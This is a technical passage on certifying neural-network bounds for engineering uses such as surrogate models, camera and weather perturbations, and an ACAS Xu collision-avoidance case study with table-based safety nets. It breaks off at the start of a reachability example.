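In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) measured how far a network's bounds can be from the true output range. They trained small networks so that their IBP or CROWN bounds would match the known output ranges of a simple noisy function of one variable. Depending on the amount of training data, the CROWN bounds covered on average 66% to 71% of the true range, and the IBP bounds 76% to 84%. The IBP ranges were on average 93% to 107% as wide as the true ones, so they had about the right width but were partly in the wrong place. The bounds contain every output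 of the networks, so the missing part of the range comes from the networks' own error.

A certified approximation error has the same limitation if the reference is another model. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network of 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a set of chaotic equations, and then trained a second network of 67,000 parameters to imitate the first. After 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, they proved that the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.6 on the chosen range. This proof does not bound the difference between either network and the Lorenz equations.

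Hsiang and colleagues proved that a weather network with 572.5 million parameters, in its six-hour forecast for one July afternoon in 2023, did not exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in a rectangle containing California, including between grid points. The highest value on the grid was 47.19 °C. The input weather data also came on a grid, so they first constructed a smooth function through it. They state that the certificate applies to that function and not to the unknown values between the measurements. The certificate also does not limit how hot California actually became, because the forecast could be wrong.

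A developer can bound a network's error relative to the physical system by adding its error relative to a simulation to the simulation's own error. If a proof limits the difference between the network and the simulation to 0.1, and the simulation was within 0.3 of the measurements on every test flight, then the network is within 0.4 of those measurements. For untested flights, the proven bound of 0.1 still holds, but the bound of 0.3 requires an interpolation assumption about the simulation's error.

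## Turning an operating range into a set of network inputs

Engineers declare operating conditions in physical terms, such as airspeed, distance and fog density, but a verifier computes bounds over a set of network inputs. The translation from conditions to inputs is valid if this set contains every input that can occur under the declared conditions. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into its problem definition for rotated images by requiring the set to contain every image that a rotation in the declared range produces. The set may also contain other inputs, which cannot make a proof wrong but can prevent the verifier from finding one.

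Suppose the declared airspeeds run from 150 to 250 knots and the sensor can be wrong by up to 5 knots in either direction. The network receives the sensor's readings, so the range to cover is 145 to 255 knots. If the software subtracts 200 from each reading and divides by 50, the network's input runs from −1.1 to 1.1. An engineer who converts the declared speeds and forgets the sensor error would get a range of −1 to 1. A proof over that range would be correct but would not apply to an aircraft flying at 250 knots with a reading of 253.

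### Combinations that cannot occur

A box that covers the full range of each input can include combinations of inputs that never occur. Suppose a landing aid receives the distance to the runway, d, and the height, h, each scaled from 0 to 1. It outputs an extra nose-down angle of 10·ReLU(h − d) degrees, which must never exceed 3 degrees. On every declared approach, the aircraft descends along a nearly straight path, so h and d differ by at most 0.1.

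The requirement fails on the full box. At h = 1 and d = 0 the output is 10 degrees, which running the network confirms. But this input puts the aircraft at its greatest height directly above the start of the runway, which no declared approach does. The verifier's result is correct for the box but is a false alarm for the declared conditions. Adding the constraint h − d ≤ 0.1 excludes this input and reduces the largest output to 1 degree.

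The bound depends on when the verifier applies the constraint. On the box alone, h − d lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's upper line is (h − d + 1)/2 and the output is at most 5(h − d) + 5. Applying the constraint only to this final expression gives a bound of 5.5 degrees, which is too loose. If the verifier applies it to the ReLU's argument first, that argument is at most 0.1, and the bound is the exact maximum of 1 degree.

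A verifier that accepts only boxes can cover the permitted band with small ones. If the engineer cuts each range into ten, 44 of the 100 squares touch the band. Some of these squares allow h − d to reach 0.3, so the bound is 3 degrees, which just meets the requirement. A related method, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), speeds up branch and bound by replacing a box with the smallest one that still contains every input satisfying a set of linear constraints. Its constraints come from splitting on ReLU states, but a physical constraint can have the same form. For the landing aid, this does not shrink the initial box because the band runs from one corner to the other. Once the verifier has restricted the distance to between 0 and 0.5, the constraint limits the height to at most 0.6.

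The constraint is an assumption, and the engineer must justify it for sensor readings as well as for the aircraft's actual state. A height sensor that sticks at 1 can produce h = 1 and d = 0 during a normal landing. If the declared conditions include such a failure, the combination belongs in the set and the 10-degree output is a real problem.

A box can also include inputs for which the requirement itself is wrong. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied a Boeing network that signals when a landing aircraft should break off its approach. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. The researchers placed a box around each of 50 simulated situations that ended in a collision and checked whether the network signalled a break-off at every point in the box. The network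 failed this check in two cases with the narrowest boxes and in five with boxes 30 times wider. The researchers suspect that the wider boxes include situations in which the vehicles would miss each other, so the landing should continue.

They also varied one input at a time to represent the failure of a single sensor. Varying the other vehicle's speed produced violations in three of 50 cases, and varying each of the remaining inputs produced a violation in one case. A set in which only one input varies is more realistic than a box in which all eight sensors fail together, but a proof over it does not cover two simultaneous failures.

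### The Airbus stress surrogate

With hundreds of inputs, an engineer can hardly list every dependence between them. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) verified research prototypes of an Airbus surrogate that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Airbus wants to plan maintenance from each aircraft's flight history instead of assuming the worst case for a whole fleet, but the full simulation is too slow for that.

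The requirement was local stability, meaning that similar loads should give similar stresses. Around each of 1,000 test points, every load could vary by up to 5%. Each predicted stress then had to stay within 5% of the original prediction, or within 1 if the original was between −10 and 10. Airbus had previously checked this by running the network at random inputs near each point, which was slow and covered the neighbourhood only partially. The new procedure first searches for violations. It then applies CROWN's linear bounds to the points where the search found none, and runs an exact solver on those still undecided, with a limit of five minutes per point. The table gives the results for a network trained for only two passes through the data.

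| Stage | Points examined | Proved stable | Violation found | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for violations | 1,000 | 0 | 442 | 558 |
| CROWN | 558 | 554 | 0 | 4 |
| Exact solver | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three stages took 16.6 seconds in total, compared with 267 seconds for the exact solver alone. For a network trained for 500 passes, the search found 448 violations, CROWN proved 529 points stable and the solver proved the remaining 23 stable. This took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the solver alone. The solver never found a violation that the search had missed, but it was needed to confirm that there were none.

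About 44% of the points were therefore unstable, but that figure depends on the box. The box lets all 216 loads vary independently, whereas many loads on an airframe rise and fall together, so some of the violating inputs may be combinations that never occur in flight. The box may also be too narrow for loads near 0, because each range is proportional to the load's value and a load of exactly 0 cannot vary at all. The network's inputs are normalised, so 0 could represent an ordinary load, depending on how the normalisation was done.

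Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that they verified the neighbourhoods of a finite number of points, not a continuous operating range. *Robustness Verification*, a later set of slides by Ducoffe (2024), reported that certified training of separate networks for five problematic outputs reduced the success rate of the searches by 5–10%.

### Why pixel noise is not a range of views or weather

For images, the usual input set is a box in which every pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. This is a reasonable model of sensor noise, but a change of viewpoint moves content from one pixel to another. Take a row of four pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the camera turns and the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1. One pixel has changed by the entire brightness range, so a noise box around the original row needs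 ε = 1 to contain the new one, and at that size it contains every possible row.

Changes in lighting cause the same difficulty. Halving the brightness of an image changes its white pixels by 0.5, so a box around the image must have an ε of at least 0.5 to include the darker version. But a box that large around any image also contains a uniform grey picture, because no brightness is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. No network could recognise a runway throughout that box, which includes pictures that no camera would take of the scene.

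*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates the second error on handwritten digits. When the verifier considered all possible inputs, the violations it found were often random noise. The researchers then required the inputs to match what an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical images, had learned about the digits, and the violations became much more meaningful. But the proof then depends on the autoencoder, because it doesn't cover any real digit that the autoencoder fails to capture.

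When a formula describes how a change affects the image, the engineer can place that formula in front of the network, as the taxiing benchmark does with its picture generator. The verifier's input is then an angle, a distance or a strength, with a range that has a physical meaning.

### Moving the camera

Rotating an image changes each pixel's brightness along a complicated curve as the angle grows. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, enclose each curve between two straight lines, which CROWN can then carry through the network. Their method, Super-DeepG, finds the lower line as follows:

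1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles and find the line that lies on or below all the sampled brightnesses and as close to them as possible on average.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the curve and the line.
3. Divide the range of angles into short pieces. On each piece, take the gap at the midpoint and subtract the Lipschitz constant times half the length of the piece. If the lowest result is −0.03, move the line down by 0.03.

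The line from step 1 might cross the curve between the sample angles, and step 3 corrects this. The Lipschitz constant follows from the rotation formula and the pixels of the original image, so it does not have to be assumed, as the constant for an unknown reference function does. However, the formula interpolates the brightness between pixels, so the proof applies to the interpolated images. A camera that really turned might record detail that the original image lacks.

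Of 100 handwritten digits, the network classified 98 correctly without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified all 98 for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. It took 0.4 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while DeepG, the method it improves on, took 211 seconds on an ordinary processor. The verifier split the range into 1-degree pieces, and with 6-degree pieces it certified only 86 digits. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65 of the 74 small colour photographs that the network classified correctly. The method currently handles only classification, so it can't yet verify a network that locates a runway in a picture, which is the researchers' eventual aim.

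Moving a camera through a scene changes the perspective of the image, unlike rotating the image in its own plane. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for how each pixel changes with the camera's position and direction when the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. They applied it to a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm, which an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers in about 1.4 milliseconds, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

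These figures are for a network trained without any attempt at robustness, so better training may raise them. The figures for camera movements also depend on the scene being flat, because buildings and trees shift against the background as the camera moves. A rotation about the camera's centre doesn't require a flat scene, but it brings new content into view at the edge of the picture, and the program has to make up those pixels. For sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees on small colour photographs, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images when they filled the missing pixels with black and 42% when they mirrored the picture's content.

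Turning a range of camera positions into a set of possible images requires a model of the three-dimensional scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and computes bounds on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions. When the blobs' depth order is uncertain, the method has to allow for several orders at once, which makes the bounds too loose.

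A method can also work from the picture back to the camera's position. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) does this for a simulated landing, computing a set of positions and angles that must contain the true ones. It declares ranges for three coordinates and three angles that cover the whole landing manoeuvre but are restricted to cases where the target on the runway is visible. The computed set contained the true position and angles in all 100 random samples. The set was larger far from the runway because many different positions there give almost the same picture.

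### Fog, night and low sun

Weather has no simple formula like the one for rotation. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used the driving simulator CARLA to produce a clear and a foggy picture from exactly the same camera position. They then declared the set of blends

image(s) = clear + s·(foggy − clear), for s from 0 to 1.

This leaves one unknown, the strength s. They divided its range into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the change in steering over each piece, at points along the whole route. They did the same for night and low sun.

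They calculated that a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees would carry a car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour. A network passed if the disturbance could not change its steering by more than 0.84 degrees, averaged over the route. On each of two roads, they tested one network trained only on clear pictures and one trained on all the conditions. With three disturbances, this gave 12 cases, and the verifier's result agreed with simulated drives in ten of them.

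In the other two, the network trained on all conditions drove an urban road safely in fog and at night but did not receive a certificate. The bounded set let the strength of the fog or darkness vary independently at each of 133 points along the road, and the researchers found sequences of strengths that exceeded the tolerance by 18% in fog and 21% at night. Real fog is patchy, but neither fog density nor darkness changes arbitrarily from point to point, so these may be false alarms from impossible combinations, like the one for the landing aid.

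On the same road, the network trained on clear pictures responded most strongly to intermediate disturbances. In fog, its average steering change was 69% of the tolerance at full strength but 101% at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at a strength of 0.60. The network would have passed in both cases if bounds had been computed only for the full-strength pictures.

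Ghalan and colleagues say that this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions. This is doubtful because the drives used the full-strength disturbance, and at that strength the average was within the tolerance. The average may not reveal the cause, since steering errors in opposite directions on different parts of the route cancel out, even if each is large enough to take the car out of its lane. Also, once a car drifts, its camera captures views that are not among the recorded ones.

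A blend also differs from a picture of thinner fog. In the standard formula, fog replaces a fraction 1 − e^(−βz) of the light from an object z metres away, where β is the fog's density. If full-strength fog has β = 0.02, then at half that density a pixel showing an object 10 metres away has made 52% of its full change, while one showing an object 100 metres away has made 73%. No single value of s gives both, so the picture of half-density fog lies outside the bounded set. The researchers had tried the formula but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to its pictures than to the simulator's, although the two looked fairly similar. They also left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

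Another approach is to train a network to imitate the sensor. *veriFIRE* (2026) does this for a wildfire detector. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for blur that verifiers could not handle, so the researchers trained a network to reproduce the formula and placed it in front of the detector. They argue that the imitation network's errors don't matter because its training and validation errors were below the sensor's noise. However, a full proof would need a certified limit on the imitation error, such as Mathiesen and colleagues computed for known equations, and a bounded set widened by that amount.

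### Signals between the samples

Many inputs are samples of continuous signals, such as vibration over time or load along a wing. A box around the samples does not restrict the signal between them, so the disturbance in the eight-sample example from Hsiang and colleagues could change the output without changing any sample. They therefore define the input set by a lower function, an upper function and a limit M on the signal's slope.

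If a signal's slope is at most M, the signal can stray by at most Mh/2 between two equal samples taken h apart. In the eight-sample example, the original sine wave has a slope of at most 6.3, and the disturbance raises the maximum to about 11. If an engineer can justify a limit of 7, that rules out the disturbance, but the signal could still stray by 0.44 between equal samples 0.125 apart. The limit may come from the physics of the sensor. A signal that never exceeds A in size and contains no frequencies above F has a slope of at most 2πFA. For A = 1 and F = 50 hertz, the slope is at most 314 per second, so with 1,000 samples per second the signal can stray by at most 0.16 between two equal neighbouring samples.

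As in their residual bounds, the function-space version of IBP keeps intervals for the function's values at chosen points, called nodes, and for its slopes throughout the small cells between them. Each kind of layer updates both:

- A linear layer that acts at each point separately treats the values as ordinary IBP does. The slopes pass through the same weights, without the added constant.
- An activation function multiplies the slope by its own derivative. For a ReLU that could be on or off, the derivative can be anything from 0 to 1.
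- An integral layer computes each output from the whole function, as a weighted integral. The program estimates the integral from the values at the nodes, then widens the result to allow for what happens between them. With cells of width h, it widens the result by 0.128·h² times the sum of the slope limits of the integrand.

The allowance in the integral layer can be very small, roughly one part in a million for a domain of length 1, a slope limit of 10 and about a million cells. After the last layer, the slope limits extend the bounds from the nodes to every point. For example, if a cell is 0.01 wide, the value at its left end lies between 0.40 and 0.42, and the slope is at most 0.5 in absolute value, then the output lies between 0.395 and 0.425 throughout the cell.

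Hsiang and colleagues also developed a function-space version of CROWN, which is tighter but much slower than IBP. For a one-layer network that solves −u″ = a, they bounded how much the output could vary under small input disturbances. The IBP bound took about half a second to compute and was 56 times as wide as the largest spread they found by random sampling. The CROWN bound took half an hour and was 4.9 times as wide. Because the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers, they bounded their eight-layer weather network only for one fixed input.

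### Inputs outside the declared set

A certificate covers only the declared set of inputs. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users overlook this and may therefore get a false sense of security from certificates. Most certificates for images limit the change in each pixel or in the image as a whole, so they usually don't cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture. A certificate also doesn't show that the image at its centre is genuine. If an attacker has already altered that image, the certificate may guarantee a wrong answer throughout the surrounding set. *Position* accepts that the network's answer stays constant if the attacker is known to remain within the certified region.

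*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) partly addresses this problem by defining the input set with a generative network that learns how real images vary. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as that network. But a failed proof produces a counterexample that the developer can inspect to see whether the tested network or the generative network is at fault. A successful proof shows that the tested network is robust over a large class of inputs.

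The reply is convincing when the set is too large, because impossible inputs turn up as strange counterexamples that the developer can recognise. It does not help when the set is too small, because a verifier cannot find a counterexample in, say, a kind of fog that the set leaves out. This gap is hard to close by modelling alone. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially in bad weather.

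Recorded data can reveal some inputs that the bounded set omits. If a flight under the declared conditions produces an input outside the set, the set is incomplete, whatever the network did with that input. When the inputs are a few sensor readings, this check takes one comparison per limit. Checking a camera image is harder because the program must determine whether any permitted combination of position, angle and lighting could have produced it. The set must also allow for ordinary sensor noise, or almost every real image will fall slightly outside it.

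## Worked case: replacing a collision-avoidance table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, avoids several of the difficulties described so far. Its inputs are a few numbers with declared ranges, and a published standard gives the correct output at every point of a grid. Engineers who want to replace the standard's tables with neural networks can therefore compare the networks with the tables box by box, but they still need an assumption about what happens between the grid points.

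### ACAS Xu and its tables

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that detect the risk of a mid-air collision and advise how to avoid it. The ACAS Xu standard is called DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe (RTCA, 2021). Once a second, the horizontal part of the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3.

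The choice depends on seven inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the ranges for an early prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of grid values in the standard's tables.

| Input | Range in the prototype | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (the other aircraft) | 0 to 60,760 ft | 41 |
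| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −180 to 180 degrees | 39 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | −180 to 180 degrees | 39 |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 100 s | 10 |
| Previous advisory | Five advisories | A separate table for each |

The designers calculated the expected cost of each advisory in advance for every combination of grid values. In flight, the system looks up the five costs and issues the advisory with the lowest one. Each table covers about 90 million states and takes up 944 MB, so the five together need 4.7 GB. The latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have only 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

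Neural networks take up far less space. The best-known set, which the verification competition also uses, has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. There are 13,305 weights and biases per network, which take up 53 kB at four bytes each, so the whole set fits into 2.4 MB.

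The networks are least accurate in states that call for a turn, where accuracy matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables at the grid points. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. An average over all states would hide this difference, because most states need no turn.

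### Keeping the table where the network fails

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid of networks and table. The networks handle most states, and a *safety net*, an extract from the table, handles the rest. They built it in five steps:

1. Cut the input range along the table's grid values, so that each box has grid points at its corners and none inside.
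2. Collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use DeepPoly's linear bounds to try to prove that every advisory the network can give anywhere in the box is one of these.
4. Pass the boxes that DeepPoly leaves undecided to Reluplex and Planet, two slower exact solvers.
5. Store every box that still fails, with the part of the table that belongs to it.

In flight, a check module tests whether any stored box contains the current input. If one does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

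The proof in step 3 is easiest when all the corners give the same advisory, say strong left. The verifier then has to show that the network's cost for strong left is lower than each of the other four costs throughout the box. It can do this by bounding four differences between outputs, as in DeepPoly's A − B example. If some corners give strong left and others strong right, the verifier has to show that at each point one of these two has a lower cost than the remaining three advisories, though which one may vary across the box. A bound on a single difference may not be enough to prove that.

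Damour and colleagues trained two new network designs, one with six hidden layers of 50 units and one with layers that narrow from 128 units to 16. They wanted the networks to memorise the table, so they trained and evaluated them on all of it. Engineers normally hold back some data to check that a network hasn't just memorised its examples. Some parts of the table were hard to learn because the costs change steeply. Within about 5,000 ft of the intruder, for instance, they rise quickly from 0 to 15,000.

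For the proofs, Damour and colleagues assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude and fixed their speeds at 438 ft/s for the drone and 414 ft/s for the intruder. This left three varying inputs and 304,000 boxes. They checked their own two sets of networks and the older published set. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes for each set, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. The exact solvers were needed mainly for boxes where ACAS Xu orders a turn. DeepPoly was usually enough where the advisories' scores were far apart.

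#### How many boxes failed, and how much memory they take

The published sizes of the safety net differ. Damour and colleagues store each failed box as its lowest and highest corners, which takes six numbers, or 24 bytes. In their text, the failed boxes take up 974 kB for the older networks but only 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for the new designs. That is about 40,600 failures for the older networks, or 13% of all boxes, and about 170 for each new design. Christensen and colleagues, summarising the same study, give 162 kB and 39 kB for the new designs, or about 6,750 and 1,600 failures at 24 bytes per box. Even these larger counts are 2% of the boxes or less.

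The 24 bytes don't include the table's costs, which the fallback also needs. A three-dimensional box has eight corners with five two-byte costs each, so these take 80 bytes, or less if neighbouring boxes share corners.

The networks' sizes are also unclear. Christensen and colleagues put them at 122 MB and 218 MB, although 45 networks with six layers of 50 units need only 2.4 MB for their weights. Boniol and colleagues cite a later estimate of about 65 MB for the networks and safety net together, with one input held fixed. All these totals are far below 4.7 GB, so the hybrid saves memory, but none is for a system verified at every speed.

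### What agreement at the corners proves

The proofs treat any advisory that the table gives at a corner of a box as correct throughout the box. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, and this assumption holds for both usual ways of reading a table between grid points. If the system uses the nearest grid point, that point is a corner of the box and gives the shared advisory. If the system interpolates linearly between the corners, each advisory's cost inside the box is a weighted average of its corner costs, so the advisory with the lowest cost at every corner also has the lowest cost throughout the box.

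In the remaining 13%, the corners differ, and interpolation can select an advisory that no corner gives. Take two neighbouring grid points and three advisories with these costs:

| Advisory | Cost at point 1 | Interpolated cost at the midpoint | Cost at point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The correct output is A at point 1 and B at point 2, but it is C throughout the middle fifth of the interval. The check would accept a network that gives A or B there and reject one that gives C.

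Whether this can happen depends on how ACAS Xu reads its table, and accounts of that differ. Boniol and colleagues, citing ED-275, write that it moves each state to the nearest grid point. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, describe the same rule for ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones. Christensen and colleagues write that the original table-based implementations interpolate the costs, and cite earlier research on compressing the tables. According to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, users have to interpolate between states, and the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. Boniol and colleagues' account deserves the most weight because it cites the standard itself. If it is right, the table never gives C in the example, and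 the corners show every advisory that the table can give in the box.

Even then, the check doesn't prove that the network and the table agree at every input, although Damour and colleagues claim exact agreement. With nearest-point reading, the table gives A in the half of the interval next to point 1. The network can give B anywhere in that half and still pass the check, even right beside point 1, where B has a cost of 10 and A has a cost of 0. If the 39 directions are evenly spaced, they are more than 9 degrees apart, so a box is about 3,300 ft wide when the intruder is 20,000 ft away. Some tolerance is unavoidable because no trained network will switch advisories exactly halfway between grid points, but the tolerance should depend on the costs. A stricter check could accept an advisory only where its cost in the table is close to the lowest.

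A network can also omit a narrow region of the table entirely and still pass. Suppose three grid points in a row give "clear of conflict", "strong left" and "clear of conflict". Both boxes between them permit "clear of conflict", so a network that never orders the turn passes. Running the network at the middle grid point exposes the error, and the engineer can then add the surrounding boxes to the safety net. Damour and colleagues ran their networks on the whole table to measure accuracy, so this check would have taken little more work.

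Irfan and colleagues avoided mixed boxes by grouping neighbouring grid points with the same advisory and drawing a box around each group. In a random sample of about 1% of these boxes, the median network gave the table's advisory in 99.66% of the volume, and the worst network in 67.03%. However, the boxes leave gaps between the groups, where a network and a table are most likely to disagree. Damour and colleagues' boxes share faces, so they form a cover for the chosen speeds.

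### What the fixed speeds leave unproved

Damour and colleagues justified the two fixed speeds by arguing that they are the worst case most of the time, since the decisions are similar if an aircraft flies more slowly. "Most of the time" and "similar" are too weak for a proof about every input. The argument also covers only slower aircraft, while the prototype's speed range extends to 1,200 ft/s for both aircraft.

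The table has 12 grid speeds for each aircraft, which gives 11 intervals each and 121 combinations of intervals. Damour and colleagues divide the full input range into 36.8 million boxes, or 304,000 for each combination. If the exact solvers took as long on every combination as they did on the fixed speeds, they would need eight to ten months per set of networks on the same equipment. They could take longer, because boxes in which the speeds also vary are harder to bound. The completed proofs hold only at exactly 438 and 414 ft/s, so they don't cover any of the 121 combinations.

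The worst speed for collisions may also not be the speed at which the network and the table disagree most. Suppose the table orders a turn once the intruder is less than 40 seconds away at its current speed, while the network has learned to order one at 17,520 ft regardless of speed. At 438 ft/s the two agree, because 40 × 438 = 17,520. At 300 ft/s the table waits until the intruder is 12,000 ft away, so the network orders the turn too early. At 600 ft/s the table orders the turn at 24,000 ft, and the network orders it 6,480 ft too late. A proof at 438 ft/s cannot reveal either error, and the safety net would contain no boxes to correct them.

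When Bak and Tran studied whole encounters with the older networks, they could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only under stricter limits on the drone's own speed.

### Rounding the inputs and testing every grid point

If the system reads its table at the nearest grid point, engineers can round the network's inputs to the same grid. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and testing all of them is a proof.

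Christensen and colleagues did this for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored each state where the advisory was wrong.

| System | Networks | States per network | Average share correct | Networks and stored states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
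| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The stored states take up 99.4% of the VCAS total, mainly because the software uses about 280 bytes for each. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format using 17 bytes per state would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. A less accurate network requires more stored states, which increases the memory needed but does not affect the correctness of the combined system.

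HCAS also fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s, but rounding makes this largely unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 1.6 microseconds per network run on a desktop computer. At that rate, running the older networks at all 450 million states in the five ACAS Xu tables would take about 12 minutes. Damour and colleagues' exact solvers needed at least two days for a single pair of speeds.

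Certified bounds are therefore unnecessary if the installed system rounds its inputs exactly as the table does, including inputs halfway between two grid points. They are needed if the network receives unrounded inputs, a case that Christensen and colleagues leave to future work.

Engineers who want exact agreement may not need a network either. Boniol and colleagues wrote each grid state as 30 bits and turned each table into a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart that tests one bit at a time. The program keeps only one copy of any identical parts of the chart, which saves much space because large regions of the table give the same advisory. Each 944 MB table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the five together take 11.9 MB. The diagrams reproduce the table's advisory at every grid point, and evaluating one took 0.45 microseconds on average, less than a third of the time a network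 took.

However, the diagrams store only the lowest-cost advisory. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the costs for all of them before choosing an advisory, so it needs the costs themselves. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also affects Damour and colleagues' proofs, which establish which advisories can have the lowest cost in a box but don't bound the errors in the costs. A network whose costs are all wrong can pass if they are in the right order, and it could then choose a bad advisory when there are two intruders.

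### The table as the specification

Damour and colleagues also drafted an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence. It has 120 elements, including "defeaters", which describe circumstances in which a claim could be false. Its main premise is that the authorities have already accepted the tables as part of the standard, so a system that gives the same advisories meets the requirement. An obvious defeater for the corner assumption is that the installed table might interpolate its costs.

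Several members of the group developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), which bases a new assurance case for ACAS Xu on draft work for a standard on machine learning in aviation. The standard's drafters expect regulators to recognise it, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, as a means of compliance, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). Gabreau and colleagues warn that their paper is a free interpretation of an unpublished draft and may need changes to fit the final text. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

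Christensen and colleagues summarize the assurance case as treating exact agreement with the table as exhaustive verification against the requirements. The 2021 proofs don't yet support this argument for ACAS Xu as a whole, because they allow some disagreement in mixed boxes and cover only one pair of speeds. Testing every grid point and rounding inputs to those points would support it for encounters with a single intruder.

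The table itself may not have every property its users expect. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that researchers had earlier proposed for the networks, and four failed on at least one of the five tables. The counterexamples were actual table entries. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which covered only some of the 45 networks. But it means that a network that copies the table faithfully can violate an expected property, and would have to depart from the table to satisfy it. A proof that the network agrees with the table doesn't show whether the table or the property is wrong, so the developer and the regulator have to decide.

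Agreement on single advisories also does not show that two aircraft stay apart. Two members of Damour's group had already worked on that problem with Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analyses the controller together with the motion of the aircraft.

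## Bounds on behaviour over time

A certified bound on a network's output covers a single decision. A collision-avoidance system makes a new decision every second, and each decision affects the next because the aircraft turns in the meantime. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of decisions and on what happens between them. The controller acts at separate moments while the aircraft moves continuously, so the time between decisions is another untested interval.

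*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state a system can reach from a given set of starting states. A *state* is the list of numbers that describe the vehicle at one moment, such as its position, speed and heading. Computing the exact set is usually intractable when the controller is a neural network. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, programs therefore compute a larger set that is cheap to obtain and certain to contain the exact one. The procedure alternates between the network and the motion, as in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026):

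1. Start with a set that contains every possible state at the moment of a decision.
2. Bound the network's command over that set, for example with CROWN.
3. Enclose all the motion that these commands can cause until the next decision, while the vehicle holds each command constant.
4. Take the set of states at the end of that motion and return to step 2.

If none of the enclosures touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period they cover.

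### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle starts between 8 and 10 metres from a wall and drives straight towards it. Once a second, a network with one ReLU sets the speed to 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) metres per second, where x is the vehicle's current distance from the wall in metres. The vehicle holds that speed until the next decision.

The speed lies between 3 and 4 over this starting range, so the vehicle covers 3 to 4 metres in the first second. Interval arithmetic puts the new distance between 8 − 4 = 4 and 10 − 3 = 7 metres. Repeating the calculation gives the following ranges.

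| Time | Distance, by intervals | Speed for the next second, by intervals | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 10 | 3 to 4 | 8 to 10 |
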